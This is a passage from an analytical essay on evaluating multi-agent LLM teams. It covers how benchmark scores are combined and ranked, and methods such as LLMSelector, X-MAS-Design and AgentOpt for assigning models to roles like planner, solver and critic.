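The same effect produces different winners in different cells. If 20 equally good chatbots competed in 25 independent cells, the expected number that would win at least one is

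20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁵) ≈ 14

X-MAS-Bench actually had ten winners, counting ties. Ten evenly matched leaders and ten weaker models would produce about nine. These comparisons are rough because the functions reuse the same domains, so the cells are not fully independent. Still, even if no model had any speciality, Ye and colleagues would probably have found that no model leads everywhere.

To test for real specialization, a researcher could randomly split the questions in every cell into two halves. They could use the first half to choose the best model in each cell and the best model overall, then use the second half to measure how far the cell winners beat the overall winner. If the models differ only in general ability, the cell winners' average advantage on the second half should vanish or turn slightly negative. If the advantage persists over many random splits, the specialization is real,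 and the size of the advantage shows how much a developer could gain by choosing a model for each cell.

Related questions, such as the two versions of a HumanEval problem, must stay in the same half. A stricter check would hold out a whole test set, for example by choosing a model for mathematics on five sets and checking it on the sixth. A model that wins only because it suits one set's answer format would then lose its advantage.

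The published scores show some signs of specialization. Qwen2.5-32B scored 3.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B at writing code, but at least 7.1 points lower at aggregating it. Comparing hundreds of pairs of models will turn up a few reversals by chance, but a seven-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance. Some models are probably better suited to some functions, though far fewer than the number of different winners suggests.

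### Rules for combining scores

Suppose m models have each taken n tasks. Let sᵢⱼ be model i's score on task j, and rᵢⱼ its rank there, with 1 the best. The simplest rule averages the scores:

mean score = (1/n) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

This keeps the size of every gap, so a large lead on one task can make up for small losses on several others. It also assumes that a point is worth the same on every task. Averaging the ranks avoids that assumption by ignoring the size of the gaps:

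mean rank = (1/n) × Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

The win rate is the share of a model's contests against the other models, over all tasks, that it wins. If a tie counts as half a win, then

win rate = (m − mean rank) / (m − 1)

so it always gives the same order as the mean rank.

The Bradley-Terry model, which underlies many rating systems, gives each model a strength θ and estimates the strengths that best explain the results of the contests:

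P(i beats k) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θₖ))

When every model has taken every task, this method gives the same order as the win rate. It is more useful when some results are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. But a single rating mixes two models' direct contests with their results against everyone else. Wang points out that this can hide how a particular pair compares, and that no single error bar per model is right for every comparison.

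### Re-ranking SwarmBench

The ranking of the ten orchestrators in *SwarmBench* depends on the rule used to combine their task scores. The table applies four rules to the published scores for SwarmBench's eight tasks, with each model's position in brackets. A standardized score is how many standard deviations a model is above or below the ten orchestrators' average on a task. The last column divides each score by that average, as AgentBench did.

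| Orchestrator | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean standardized score | Mean ratio to task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 (1) | 1.63 (1) | 1.38 (1) | 1.56 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 (2) | 3.56 (2) | 0.58 (2) | 1.11 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.62 (3) | 5.00 (3) | 0.20 (3) | 1.03 (5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.38 (4) | 5.44 (4) | 0.04 (6) | 0.97 (6) |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.30 (5) | 5.56 (5) | 0.05 (5) | 0.92 (8) |
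| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.63 (6) | 5.63 (6) | 0.07 (4) | 1.03 (4) |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 35.29 (7) | 6.63 (9) | −0.30 (8) | 0.94 (7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.05 (8) | 6.38 (8) | −0.38 (9) | 0.88 (9) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 (9) | 6.19 (7) | −0.24 (7) | 1.07 (3) |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.15 (10) | 9.00 (10) | −1.40 (10) | 0.48 (10) |

Switching from mean score to mean rank leaves the top six in place. Kimi K2.5 moves from ninth to seventh and Doubao-seed-1-8 from seventh to ninth. Kimi came second at diagnosing software failures and at the treasure hunt, where scores were so low that second place added little to its average.

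AgentBench's rule, which divides each score by the average for that task, puts Kimi third. The orchestrators averaged 4.3 on the treasure hunt, so Kimi's 8.33 there counts as 1.93, while its 76.52 at reviewing papers counts as 1.04. GLM-5.1 delivered no treasure and falls to eighth.

### Weights that nobody chose

In an unweighted average, tasks on which scores vary widely have more influence on the ranking, even though every task has the same weight. On *SwarmBench*, the standard deviation of orchestrators' scores is 20.0 points for downloading files, 10.1 for mathematics and 3.2 for software failures, so file downloads have about six times the influence of software failures in the mean score. If Gao and colleagues had left out file downloads, DeepSeek V3.2 would have ranked sixth instead of fourth, and Gemini 3 Flash fourth instead of sixth.

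Dividing by the task average shifts influence to tasks that nearly every model fails, so the treasure hunt counts about seven times as much as reviewing papers. Luck also matters most on these hard tasks. A typical orchestrator scored 4.6 on software failures, and with 50 samples that score's standard error could be as high as 3.0 points, nearly as large as the spread between the models. Kimi's third place therefore depends heavily on very weak evidence.

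Standardizing scores gives every task the same spread. This is a reasonable default when there is no natural way to compare points on different tasks, but it gives a task full influence even if its spread is mostly due to chance.

The choice of tasks also determines how much each domain or function counts in the ranking. In *SwarmBench*, aggregation counts least because only two of the eight tasks focus on it. Adding a second, similar coding test to a benchmark increases the weight of coding. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 systems on more than 50 agent benchmarks and found that a single underlying component explained 67.1% of the variation in their scores. Many benchmarks in a long list may therefore measure the same general ability. The remaining third of the variation has little effect on an average, but it could matter a great deal to a developer with an unusual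 application.

### Why no rule is perfect

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every way of combining rankings has a flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

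- No single task decides the final order regardless of the others.
- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, so adding or removing other models cannot change it.
- The rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean rank fails the condition about other models, and *SwarmBench* contains an example. GLM-5.1 has a mean rank of 5.56, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 5.63. Without Doubao-seed-1-8, Gemini would be ahead with 5.13 to GLM's 5.31, even though neither model's scores would change. Doubao beats Gemini on four tasks but beats GLM on only two, so removing it helps Gemini more.

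A rule could instead compare each pair of models separately and favour the one that wins more tasks. Other models then have no influence on a pair's result, but the results across pairs can form a cycle. In an example Zhang and Hardt constructed with nine tasks, the first model beats the second on six, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

The theorem does not apply to mean scores, because they use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Removing Doubao does not change any other model's mean score. However, using means requires assuming that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another.

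Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are. Their diversity measure is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random. They then searched for the changes that most disturb the final ranking but ought to be irrelevant. For benchmarks that rank by win rate, they added weaker models. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models without reordering them. Across seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks, more diverse benchmarks were generally less stable.

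These are worst cases found by a search, so an ordinary leaderboard update would usually do less damage. For score-based benchmarks, the trade-off also results partly from the method, because the search could randomize up to 99% of a task's answers. That almost deletes the task, and deleting a task matters more when the others disagree with it. Milder changes can still cause instability. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of open models, at least one model could move by 45% of the length of the list even when every task kept at least half of its answers.

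By the same measure, *SwarmBench* has a diversity of about 0.59, compared with 0.16 for GLUE, an older collection of language tests, and 0.82 for OpenLLM. A benchmark for multi-agent roles should be diverse, since it is meant to show whether different models suit different jobs. That diversity tends to make its overall ranking fragile, which is a good reason to emphasize that ranking less.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

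In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, while real benchmarks produce much more orderly ones. They studied language models on 57 school and university subjects, comparing each pair of models by majority vote across measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length. The results formed a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

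Agreement between the measures explains much of this. The order was always consistent when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and consistent 80.84% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. This is reassuring for benchmarks whose tasks mostly give similar rankings, but less so for a comparison of planning, criticism and aggregation, where the tester hopes to find rankings that differ.

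Their advice still works when the measures disagree. A tester should first check whether the pairwise results form a complete order. If they don't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the tester can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, and let users choose from it based on their priorities.

With the tasks in *SwarmBench* as voters, this method ranks GPT-5.4 first, because it beats each of the other nine orchestrators on most tasks. Qwen3-30B comes last because it loses to all the others. The method leaves the remaining eight in a single group because ties link them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B each win four tasks against the other, and Qwen3.5-397B also ties with Gemini 3 Flash. This grouping is cautious, since Sonnet clearly beats most of the others, but the evidence for first and last place is much stronger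 than for any exact position in between.

### What to publish instead of one list

The most useful thing to publish is a table giving the score for every cell, with its standard error and the number of questions and runs, along with the results for individual questions so that readers can make paired comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error of that difference. If the interval includes zero, readers can't tell from the benchmark which model is better.

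A reader can limit the uncertainty in *SwarmBench* without seeing the individual results. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average μ, their standard deviation is at most √(μ(1 − μ)), so the standard error is at most about 2.1 points for an orchestrator's overall average and about 3.0 for the difference between two orchestrators. GPT-5.4's lead of 7.0 points is therefore convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead of 2.9 over Qwen3.5-397B is too small to be sure of given these limits, though a paired test might settle which is better.

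An overall ranking can then list groups of tied models instead of single positions. The groups may overlap, because A can be tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly better than C. Testing every pair also requires a stricter standard of evidence, because 27 models form 351 pairs, and about 18 of them would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good.

Finally, users should be able to set the weights themselves. If w꜀ is the importance of cell c to a particular application, and the weights add up to 1, a model's score for that application is

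Σ w꜀ × score in cell c

A developer building a research assistant might give half the weight to writing long surveys and half to filling tables from web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then lead GPT-5.4 by 45.2 to 43.4, reversing their overall order. But each of these scores uses only 100 of the 400 samples, so its standard error could be nearly five points. The developer would learn more from running several hundred extra samples of those two tasks than from changing how all eight are averaged.

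## Picking the best scorer for each role

The simplest way to use role scores is to give each role to the candidate model that scored highest in it. A developer with a table of role scores can do this in minutes without running any teams. Whether it produces a good team depends on how role scores relate to team scores.

### When the rule works

Let T(m₁, …, m_H) be the team score when model m₁ fills the first role, m₂ the second, and so on. The rule finds the best possible team if this condition holds in every role:

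If model a's role score is at least as high as model b's, replacing b with a never lowers T, whichever models fill the other roles.

We can prove this by starting with any team and replacing its models, one role at a time, with the top scorer for each role. No replacement lowers the team score, so the team of top scorers does at least as well as any other.

The condition still allows models to affect one another. A better planner might add 20 points with one worker and none with another. The condition fails only if a model with a higher role score makes some team worse.

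Here are invented team scores for two models, X and Y, that can each plan or work:

| | X works | Y works |
|---|---|---|
| X plans | 60 | 70 |
| Y plans | 75 | 50 |

Suppose Y writes good but terse plans, and works well only when its instructions are detailed. A tester who compares planners with X as the fixed worker finds Y better, 75 to 60. A tester who compares workers with X as the fixed planner also finds Y better, 70 to 60. The rule then puts Y in both roles, which gives the worst of the four possible teams.

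Both role scores are accurate, but each depends on the partner used in the test. There are four ways to choose the fixed planner and the fixed worker, and picking the best scorer for each role gives a different team under each one.

Solo scores are no substitute for role scores, since the best pair that Hua and colleagues found had a weak model as its planner.

### LLMSelector: scoring roles inside the team

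*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* presents LLMSelector, a search method that scores each model in its role while the rest of the team is running. The analysis behind it treats every final answer as right or wrong and makes three assumptions:

- Better work in one role never turns a right final answer into a wrong one.
- On any given question, the ranking of models for a role is the same whichever models fill the other roles.
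- A model that does better in its own role never makes another role's work worse.

The paper acknowledges that the last two do not always hold in practice.

To score a role, LLMSelector uses another language model as a diagnoser. The diagnoser sees the team's layout, the question, the correct answer, and what every role received and wrote. It then judges how well the role did its job. The role's score is

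diagnoser's judgement + γ × final result

where the final result is 1 if the team answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much that counts. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a random assignment as the starting team for every training question.
2. Take the next role in turn.
3. For each question, try every candidate in that role with the other roles fixed, and keep the one with the highest score.
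4. Adopt the assignment that is now most common across the questions.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the adopted assignment has stayed the same for a full cycle of roles or the budget runs out.

For each question, one cycle tries each model once in each role, which is usually far fewer runs than testing every assignment.

The paper proves that this search finds the best assignment for the training questions if the assumptions hold and each question has only one best assignment. Because answers are either right or wrong, the second condition means that only one assignment can answer each question correctly. Ordinary tasks don't meet this condition. On LiveCodeBench, a team running entirely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89% and one running entirely on Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87%, so both must have been right on at least 76% of the questions. Since the proof doesn't cover such tasks, the evidence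 that LLMSelector works on them comes from its experiments.

Those experiments used ten models from 2024. Prompt tuning in this table means using DSPy, a library that improves prompts automatically, on a team running on GPT-4o. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Best single-model team | Prompt tuning | LLMSelector | Gain over best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (LiveCodeBench) | 89 | 87 | 95 | 6 |
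| Writing a paragraph with 20 to 30 set concepts (CommonGenHard) | 75 | 71 | 84 | 9 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 21 | 22 | 28 | 7 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 65 | 68 | 70 | 5 |
| TableArithmetic | 30 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| TableBias | 44 | 0 | 100 | 56 |

The paper reports gains of 5% to 70%, but the two largest come from synthetic tasks with only 100 questions each. On the four ordinary tasks, the gains are 5 to 9 points. (The paper lists 11 points for CommonGenHard, but 84 minus 75 is 9.) These gains are still useful, and the baseline is hard to beat because it is whichever of ten models did best on the test questions.

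The method worked best on TableArithmetic. One role finds an entry in a large table, and the other solves the problem written there, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" The answer is 49, because a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right entries but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong entry. With Claude finding the entries and Gemini solving the problems, the pair answered every question correctly.

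A search guided only by team scores can get stuck on this task. When GPT-4o mini fills both roles, replacing it in only one does not raise the score, because the other role still fails. The diagnoser can detect that Claude found the right entry even when the final answer is wrong, so the search keeps Claude in the first role and moves on to the second.

Picking the best scorer for each role has a weakness when several roles do the same job. In the SimpleQA team, three roles each draft an answer to the same question, so the rule would give all three to the same model. LLMSelector instead chose GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On one question they answered 8, 3 and −18, and the GPT-4o debaters correctly settled on 3. When GPT-4o filled every role, all three drafters answered 8, so the debaters had no correct draft to choose. A drafter can be valuable because it makes different mistakes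 from the others, which individual scores don't measure.

### X-MAS-Design: using a published table

LLMSelector needs training questions and many runs of the team. Ye and colleagues tried a simpler method, X-MAS-Design, which chooses models using X-MAS-Bench's published scores. It keeps an existing multi-agent system's prompts and layout, and gives each role to the available model with the best score for that function and domain. They report that this takes a person less than a minute.

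They first tried it with four chatbots: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are average scores over mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance:

| System | Best single-model team | Mixed team | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.72 | 66.06 | 2.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 64.33 | 67.29 | 2.96 |
| DyLAN | 62.73 | 65.90 | 3.17 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 60.14 | 65.85 | 5.71 |

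Qwen2.5-32B was the best single model in all four systems. Most of the mixed teams' advantage came from mathematics, where they beat the best single-model team by 3.2 to 8.4 points, and from science, where they led by 0.8 to 7.2. In coding they led by 2.0 points at most. In medicine and finance they sometimes tied or lost.

The spacing of the scores implies about 250 questions in each domain except finance, which has 75. An average over the five domains then has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The lead in X-MAS-Proto is fairly convincing, while the other three are only suggestive. All four leads are in the same direction, but they are not independent results because the teams answered the same questions with the same models.

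To check whether the benchmark's guidance mattered, Ye and colleagues tried five arbitrary assignments of models to roles in X-MAS-Proto on mathematics questions. The guided team beat all five. Three of the five scored slightly higher than the best single-model team, one scored slightly lower, and one scored only 24.8%.

This comparison is too easy for the guided team because all five arbitrary teams include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 10.40 when it filled every role in X-MAS-Proto. A developer could rule out that model after one quick trial, without a benchmark of 1.7 million evaluations. With only five other teams, the guided team would also have a one in six chance of coming first if its models had been chosen arbitrarily. A better test would compare the guided team with dozens of random assignments of the three capable models.

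### Whether the teams followed the scores

The guided team for mathematics did not follow the rule in most of its roles. This table compares its models with the highest scorers among the four candidates:

| Role | Top scorer in mathematics | Model in the guided team |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Solver | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Evaluator | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
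| Reviser | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Aggregator | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |

The guided team gave only two of its five roles to the top scorer for that role. Two of the supposedly arbitrary teams also had the top scorer in two roles, so the guided team's win over them is weak evidence that following the scores helps.

Of the 25 choices for X-MAS-Proto across all five domains, 20 can be checked against the published top-three lists. Six of those did not go to the best-scoring candidate. Some of the differences are trivial, such as 0.3 points for the mathematics planner. But the coding solver was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored at least eight points below Qwen2.5-32B at answering coding questions. This manual choice may still have been better than picking the top scorer, since a team running entirely on the Coder model beat one running on Qwen2.5-32B in three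 of the four systems.

A more serious problem is that some of the "mixed" teams were not mixed. In seven cases, the appendix lists the same model in every role, so the team should match the single-model team in the main results. All seven nevertheless scored higher:

| System and domain | Model in every role | Single-model result | "Mixed" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate, science | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.80 | 39.20 |
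| DyLAN, science | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.00 | 38.80 |
| DyLAN, medicine | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41.60 | 47.20 |
| DyLAN, medicine | Qwen2.5-72B | 44.00 | 46.80 |
| LLM-Debate, science | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41.60 | 44.40 |
| LLM-Debate, finance | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.00 | 80.00 |
| LLM-Debate, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.67 | 56.67 |

The last four rows come from a second experiment, which combined a chatbot with a reasoning model. Chance could explain some of these differences, but probably not seven increases out of seven, one of them 30 points. The harness settings may have changed between runs, or the appendix may list the wrong models. Without AIME 2024, the average increase is 4.4 points, more than the mixed chatbot teams' lead in three of the four systems. Whatever caused these increases could also have inflated the genuinely mixed teams' scores.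 The size of the benefit from mixing will remain uncertain until someone reruns both kinds of team under the same settings.

### The AIME result

In the paper's second experiment, Ye and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-72B, a chatbot, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, in X-MAS-Proto. The mixed team scored 70% on AIME 2024, while the all-chatbot team scored 23.33% and the all-reasoner team scored zero.

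AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the mixed team solved 21 and the chatbot team seven. The standard error of the 70% score is about eight points, but a gap of 14 problems is too large to be due to chance. The baseline is a problem, however, because the mixed team used the reasoning model in every role except planner, according to the appendix. Replacing only the planner therefore raised the score from zero to 70%.

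A model that can solve 21 of these problems with another model's plan should be able to solve a few with its own. Most likely, its plans never reached the solvers in a usable form, because of the token limit or a format failure. In AgentVerse, the all-reasoner team's score likewise rose from zero to 50% when the chatbot took over only the role assignment.

This explanation fits the findings in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the full R1 model is sensitive to prompts and worse than existing models at producing structured output. The distilled model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs, so it may well have the same problems.

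The reasoning model also does about as well without a team. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page for the distilled model lists a solo score of 72.6% on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem above the mixed team's 70%. The two tests probably used different settings, but these scores give a developer little reason to pay for several agents.

AIME 2024 is also one of the test sets in X-MAS-Bench, so the scores used to assign models to roles already included it. Ye and colleagues ran two more tests outside the benchmark. On AIME 2025, the mixed team scored 46.67%, the chatbot team 13.33% and the reasoner team 10.00%. On MATH-MAS, a set of multi-step problems, the scores were 48.13%, 14.18% and 5.97%, in the same order. The mixed team's advantage carries over to new questions, but the reasoner team's scores are again suspiciously low, and there is no solo score for comparison.

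When mathematics is excluded, the mixed teams' average lead over the better single-model team falls from 7.4 to 16.3 points to 3.4 to 8.7 points. The role scores may have helped with one important choice, since the reasoning models scored poorly at planning in X-MAS-Bench, which would have given a developer reason not to use one as the planner.

### Choosing role by role in newer systems

A published table gives one ranking for a whole domain, but the best model for a role may vary from question to question. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns roles separately for each question. Each candidate model writes a proposal for each role, the candidates score one another's proposals against criteria for that role, and the model with the highest-scoring proposal gets the role. This method beat teams running on one model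 by up to 74.8% and random assignments by up to 29.7%. The comparison with random assignment is the better test of the selection method, because those teams also mix models. Typical gains would be smaller than these maximums, and the selection step adds model calls to every question.

The UniMASO experiments by Cai and colleagues give some idea of what role-by-role selection misses. UniMASO first searches for better prompts and models one agent at a time, then adjusts the choices together. Without the second stage, the average score fell from 70.40 to 68.49, while the cost of running the team barely changed. The score fell most on graduate-level science, by 4.5 points, and rose by 0.2 on questions spanning several documents. The team chosen without the second stage scored 1.3 points below the best single-model team but cost less than a sixth as much to run.

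The full search chose different models for different jobs. It most often chose the small Qwen3.5-9B for agents that organized or summarized information (43.5% of selections) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for reasoning and verification (45.5%). This supports the basic idea behind role scores, that some jobs need less capable models than others.

### Choosing the roles to suit the model

A developer with only one model available may still need to decide how much of a team to build around it. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this for teams in which every agent runs on the same model. It uses a short profile of the model to help decide which roles to include and which agents should exchange messages.

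The profile records whether the model correctly answers each of 48 questions, 12 each in code, quantitative reasoning, basic mathematics and general knowledge. To order the questions by difficulty, the researchers tested four models of increasing strength and discarded any question that a weaker model solved and a stronger one missed. They also discarded questions that all four missed.

For each new question, the system estimates how relevant each domain is and weights the profile to match. It combines the weighted profile with the question's content to represent how capable the model is likely to be. To train this step, Wang and colleagues had 14 models attempt each question ten times and used their success rates as the target. A second step chooses the roles and connections. Its training favours small teams with few messages when the model would probably succeed alone, and larger teams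 when it would probably fail.

With GPT-4o, these teams averaged 93.81% on six tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming, compared with 80.76% for GPT-4o alone and 90.10% for G-Designer, which adapts the connections between agents to the question but does not profile the model.

The researchers also compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects:

| Model | Alone | G-Designer | With profile |
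|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 83.01 | 88.89 | 89.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.70 | 85.62 | 87.58 |
| GPT-4o | 80.30 | 87.14 | 92.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.79 | 84.31 | 87.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.40 | 67.32 | 70.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.67 | 70.58 | 77.78 |

The profile-based teams scored highest with every model, but the test has only 153 questions. The gain over G-Designer is one question for GLM 5.1 and three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that had no part in building the system. The larger gain for GPT-4o is hard to interpret because G-Designer's score of 87.14% is not possible in a single run on 153 questions. That score may be an average or come from another version of the test.

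The token savings are more persuasive. With the three stronger models, the profile-based teams used 36% fewer tokens per question than G-Designer's. Profiling a new model took about 40,000 tokens on average, which the savings offset after 28 questions, excluding the computation used to train the system. When Wang and colleagues removed the profile, token use rose by 155% and the average score on three of the tests fell by three points. Replacing the profile with a written description of the model doubled token use and reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

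A 48-question profile still gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. On new questions, the system's predictions of the success rate were off by 23 percentage points on average. The profile also covers subjects rather than functions, so it contains no direct evidence of how well a model plans, criticizes or combines other agents' work. A developer could build a similar profile from short tests of those functions and use it to narrow the candidates for each role before running complete teams.

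## Testing whole combinations of models

A developer can run complete teams and score only the final result, which avoids having to work out how role scores combine. Each assignment of models to roles is then a single candidate with one score. That score reflects any terse plan, lost message or unreadable reply that affected the final answer, although it doesn't show which role was at fault.

Hua and colleagues built AgentOpt, an open-source Python package that lets developers run these comparisons on their own systems. It records each team's accuracy, cost and response time. Subtracting the weighted cost and response time from the accuracy gives the objective J(c).

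Two teams tested on HotpotQA show how the weights affect the choice. The most accurate team scored 74.27%, cost $2.64 for 199 questions and took 5.0 seconds per question. Another scored 71.83%, cost $0.13 and took 3.1 seconds. The first team gives about five more correct answers for an extra $2.51, or roughly 52 cents each. A developer who values a correct answer at less than that is better off with the second team, even before considering its speed.

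### Running every combination

Hua and colleagues tested nine models. The most expensive was Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Ministral 3 8B cost $0.15 for either. They ran every possible assignment on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Roles | Assignments | Best assignment | Score (%) | Cost of running all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Planner, solver | 81 | Ministral 3 8B, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.27 | $51.90 |
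| MathQA (mathematics) | Answerer, critic | 81 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.84 | $123.87 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | One agent | 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.75 | $4.71 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | One agent | 9 | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next, tied | 70.00 | $84.80 |

The last two benchmarks have only one role, so they are ordinary comparisons of single models. On GPQA Diamond, the strongest model came first, as most people would guess, and Kimi K2.5 came second at 72.73%. Of the three models that tied on BFCL, Opus cost $60.13 for the 200 tasks, while Qwen3 Next cost only $1.90.

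### A planner that answers for itself

The HotpotQA team with Opus as both planner and solver scored only 31.71%, because Opus as planner often answered from memory and the solver never ran its searches. According to the logs, the solver was never called in seven of the nine teams with Opus as planner. All nine scored between 31.71% and 31.96%, which is consistent with the choice of solver making no difference.

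These nine scores are close to one result repeated. AgentOpt stores each model's replies and reuses them when another team makes an identical call. Four of the nine teams have exactly the same accuracy, cost and response time.

DAPLab's *Why Your Agent Needs a Model Combo Optimizer* (2026), an earlier post from a Columbia University laboratory, reports a much higher score of about 73% for Opus in both roles. The page for the AgentOpt package gives the same figure. The lower figure is more credible. The post also reports that GPT-4.1, when asked to propose a team, chose one that scored only 34%, because it did not predict that Ministral would plan better than Opus. If Opus in both roles had scored 73%, that mistake would have lowered the score by only about two points.

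The published results show that searching one role at a time inside the running team would find the winning pair, Ministral and Opus. The search starts with any planner, finds the best solver for it, then finds the best planner for that solver, and keeps alternating. It reaches the winning pair from all nine starting planners, and from seven of them it needs to test only 17 of the 81 teams. DAPLab also argues that choosing a model for each role separately would never find this pair, which is true of choosing by solo scores but not of this search.

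### The model's fault or the harness's

The 43-point gap was measured in a harness that let Opus, the planner, skip the solver. *SwarmBench* bars its orchestrators from answering the task themselves. A similar rule here would have forced Opus to delegate, but we can't tell from these scores how well it would have planned.

The result is still partly due to the model, because the other planners had the same freedom and most made better use of the solver. Averaged over all nine solvers, teams scored 62.8% with Claude 3 Haiku as planner, 61.0% with Ministral, 38.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.9% with Opus. The two newer Claude models may both tend to answer directly.

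A developer should also ask whether this task needs a planner. The 81 teams did not include Opus working alone with the search tools. If the best planner is the one that passes questions on most reliably, Opus might do just as well without a planner. *You're Hired* (2026) found that teams can do worse than a single model. In a system where several models refine answers, teams chosen for their members' high solo scores got 60.2% on arithmetic problems and 36.1% on programming problems, compared with 65.6% and 47.0% for the best single model.

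An experiment by Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, shows how much a harness can change a comparison of teams. Barrak placed three models in eight combinations of planner, executor and critic, all answering multiple-choice questions. In the simple version, each agent saw the question and the previous answer, and then gave its own. In the structured version, the harness also checked each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. These are six of the teams' scores on 127 programming questions, in percent (the paper names the Claude model as both 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4):

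| Planner | Executor | Critic | Simple handover | Structured handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 71.65 | 98.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude | GPT-4o | 71.65 | 99.21 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 73.23 | 88.98 |
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 61.42 | 97.64 |

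With the simple handover, the critic almost completely determined the score. GPT-4o scored 69.29% alone, and a team of two Gemini agents with GPT-4o as the critic scored only 71.65%, although Gemini alone scored 99.21%. GPT-4o was probably answering the questions again instead of checking the answers it received. With the structured handover, the same team scored 98.43%.

In the structured version, five of these six teams scored within 1.6 points of each other, but a tester who used only the simple version would have concluded that the critic had to be Gemini. The effect depends on the task. On a set of logic questions, the handover changed no team's score by more than 3.9 points.

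Based on the HotpotQA results, developers should not choose Opus as the planner if they must use that harness as it stands. If they can edit it, they should first require the planner to call the solver and then test the models again.

### When the critic matters

In MathQA, the critic reviews the answerer's solution and can send it back up to three times. With Opus as the answerer, scores ranged only from 95.95% to 98.84% across the nine critics. Hua and colleagues conclude that the critic has little effect once the answerer is strong enough.

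The choice of critic mattered far more when the answerer was weak. Claude 3 Haiku scored 89.66% with Opus as its critic and about 59% with Qwen3 32B. But the strong critic was still poor value. Haiku and Opus together cost $2.26 for the test, while gpt-oss-20b, as both answerer and critic, scored 94.54% for $0.08.

The order of the top MathQA teams is less certain than it looks because many runs are missing. Running 81 teams on 200 questions should give 16,200 results, but the published total is 14,961. If each answer is either right or wrong, the winning team's score of 98.84% means it was scored on at most 173 of the 200 questions.

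If the missing runs were failures, the winner solved at most 171 of the 200 questions, or 85.5%. Every team with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the answerer would then beat it, with scores between 92.5% and 94.5%, apparently on all 200 questions. If a fault at the provider caused the gaps, leaving those runs out is reasonable. Publishing the number of completed runs for each team, and the reasons for any missing ones, would show which explanation is right.

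### Searching without testing every team

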